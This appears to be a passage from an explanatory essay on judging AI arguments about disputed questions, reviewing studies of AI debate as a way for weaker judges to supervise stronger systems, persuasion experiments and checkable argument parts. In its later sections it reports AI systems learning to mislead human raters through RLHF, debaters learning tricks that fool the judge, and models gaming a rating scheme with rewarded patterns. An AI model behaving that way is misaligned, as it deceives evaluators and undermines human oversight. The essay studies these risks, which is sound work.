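where *r* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.19 gives 56%, and the human ratings' 0.07 gives 52%, which is almost a coin toss. Choosing between two forecasters by their average ratings does better, at 67%. So if a system and a historian each offer one argument about one dispute, the quality of the writing should hardly move us. Comparing their arguments across dozens of disputes would be more useful, if the correlation held there.

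The human raters seem to have rewarded effort. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of an explanation's length, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of a single forecast. People did better in the separate study, where their ratings of how helpful an explanation was predicted the accuracy of single forecasts as well as GPT-4o's did. Their ratings were still much worse than GPT-4o's at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

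There are three reasons not to rely on these ratings to judge a system on disputed questions. First, GPT-4o scored the patterns, but the researchers weighted them by fitting the scores to known outcomes, so there would be no combined rating without an answer key. Second, the rating is better for identifying weak forecasters than the best ones, and a system that might surpass the experts would have to be compared with the best. Third, people wrote the explanations, mostly before anyone planned to score them this way. A language model can include a comparison class and a "however" in every answer, and these patterns would then no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

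In an experiment within the earlier tournament, organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged by how well their explanations followed a set of guidelines. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that, with training and teamwork held constant, telling them this made their explanations about 21 words longer but improved their accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Training added 16 words and improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, and working in a team added 9 words and improved it by 0.18.

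### Letting two systems argue

A reader may miss the weak points in a single argument, but an opponent has a reason to expose them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two equally strong AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, which would let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

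Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an early trial with pictures of handwritten digits. Two systems could see the whole picture, and one argued for the wrong digit. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. After six rounds, the judge named the right digit 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels.

The first encouraging results with language models came in 2024, when Akbir Khan and colleagues gave two models a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. Another model, which couldn't read the story, judged the debate. After the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive, the judge chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate.

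But the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and in some versions the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Debate may have helped mainly by drawing the judge's attention to the right passages. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work as showing that, without such a hidden text, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In most disputes among historians, both sides already have the same sources.

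Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, also objected in Quanta Magazine that the test questions had clearly right or wrong answers. A study published the following year seems to address this by using claims that the public disputes.

### Are controversial claims disputed claims?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about Covid and 34 sceptics. Each person judged whether a claim was true, then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or questioned one copy, an adviser arguing for a side chosen at random. Then they judged the claim again:

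| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after one adviser | Debate's lead at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points are debate's lead over a single adviser, though the study's summary presents them as improvements. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

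The answer key came from CheckCOVID, a collection of claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues kept only claims that met several conditions, including that they could be verified using reliable sources. One such claim is that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Members of the public argue about claims like this, but the researchers needed ones with an answer in the scientific literature. The experiment therefore shows that debate can move people towards the experts' answer, but it doesn't test whether debate helps when experts disagree.

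Carro and colleagues' own experiments have the same limit. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

This is weaker evidence for debate than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, at a level worse than guessing, so some of the rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be luck with groups that small. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise isn't statistically significant.

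AI judges gave mixed results. After reading debates, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a disputed question, nobody knows whether the debaters are better at this, because that is what the debate was supposed to help establish.

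### Convincing without being right

Rahman and colleagues' results for the single adviser show that convincing someone can be weak evidence that an argument is correct. The adviser changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when it was right and the judge had been wrong, and 51% of the time when it was wrong and the judge had been right. Because more judges had started out right than wrong, the adviser moved 71 of them from right to wrong and 62 from wrong to right.

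The judges also became overconfident. After questioning an adviser, they stated confidence levels that gave a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. After a debate, their score was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

The researchers had assigned the adviser's side at random, and a system that argues for the answer it finds most likely would mislead people less often. But in tests of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by packing in information, which a careful reader might take as a sign of good research.

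Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. If a system wins a debate against a panel of historians, the audience may therefore have learned only that it argues better than the historians do.

A system can learn to mislead even if nobody trains it to persuade. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of this training on difficult reading questions and programming tasks, giving people only a few minutes to evaluate each answer. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. On the reading questions, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points.

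A capable opponent should reduce this danger, since it can point out a false claim before the judge accepts it. In Khan's experiment, making the debaters more persuasive made the judge more accurate. But Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics and also taught the debaters tricks that worked on the judge. Supervision may also become harder as systems grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of contest between a supervisor and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four fell as the stronger system improved.

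### Which parts of an argument can someone check?

A judge is harder to fool about claims that she can check for herself. In the system's argument about the 20,000 lost jobs, some parts have answers that don't depend on anyone's view of the minimum wage:

| Part of the argument | What someone can check | What still needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | Whether each study exists and reports the stated result | Whether the study is any good |
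| Calculations | Whether the same data and method give 20,000 | Whether the method suits the question |
| Logic | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true |
| Stated uncertainty | Whether claims given 90% check out about 90% of the time | Whether 90% is right for a claim nobody can check |
| Omissions | Whether the system left out a relevant study | How much that study should have mattered |

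The system's stated uncertainty is easiest to test on small claims within the argument. Before anyone opens the sources, the system could give a probability that each study reports a particular result. If it gives 90% to a hundred such claims and only 70 are true, it is overconfident about what it has read, and its confidence about the lost jobs deserves less trust too.

Checking the middle column takes more skill than it might seem. Even the specialists in the DeepFact experiment accepted many planted errors when they worked alone. AI agents can help with the search, as they did in that experiment, if a person can open the source and confirm what the agents found.

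A tester can also check a method by using it on data where the right answer is known, as Miao and colleagues did with their shuffled data. An economist could invent employment figures, build in a loss of 5,000 jobs, and see whether the system's method finds it. If the method finds a loss of 20,000, readers have a reason to reject it whichever side they favour.

Suppose the argument needs ten independent premises and a reader gives each one a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If she confirms eight of them through checks that economists on both sides could accept, the chance rises to 0.95², or 90%.

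The calculation changes if economists dispute one of the remaining premises, such as the premise that neighbouring states show what would have happened without the raise. An economist who gives that premise a 50% probability gives the whole argument 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Another who gives it 90% arrives at about 86%. The two still disagree about the argument, even though they have confirmed the same eight premises and agree about the ninth.

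*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade the judge. This could quickly settle a dispute between two economists if one of them had copied a figure wrongly. But Card and Krueger's comparison of restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania depended on whether employment in the two states would have moved together if New Jersey had not raised its minimum wage. Someone can check whether it moved together before the increase. Whether it would have continued to do so can't be observed and has to be judged, and a reader's answer may depend on what she already believes about the minimum wage.
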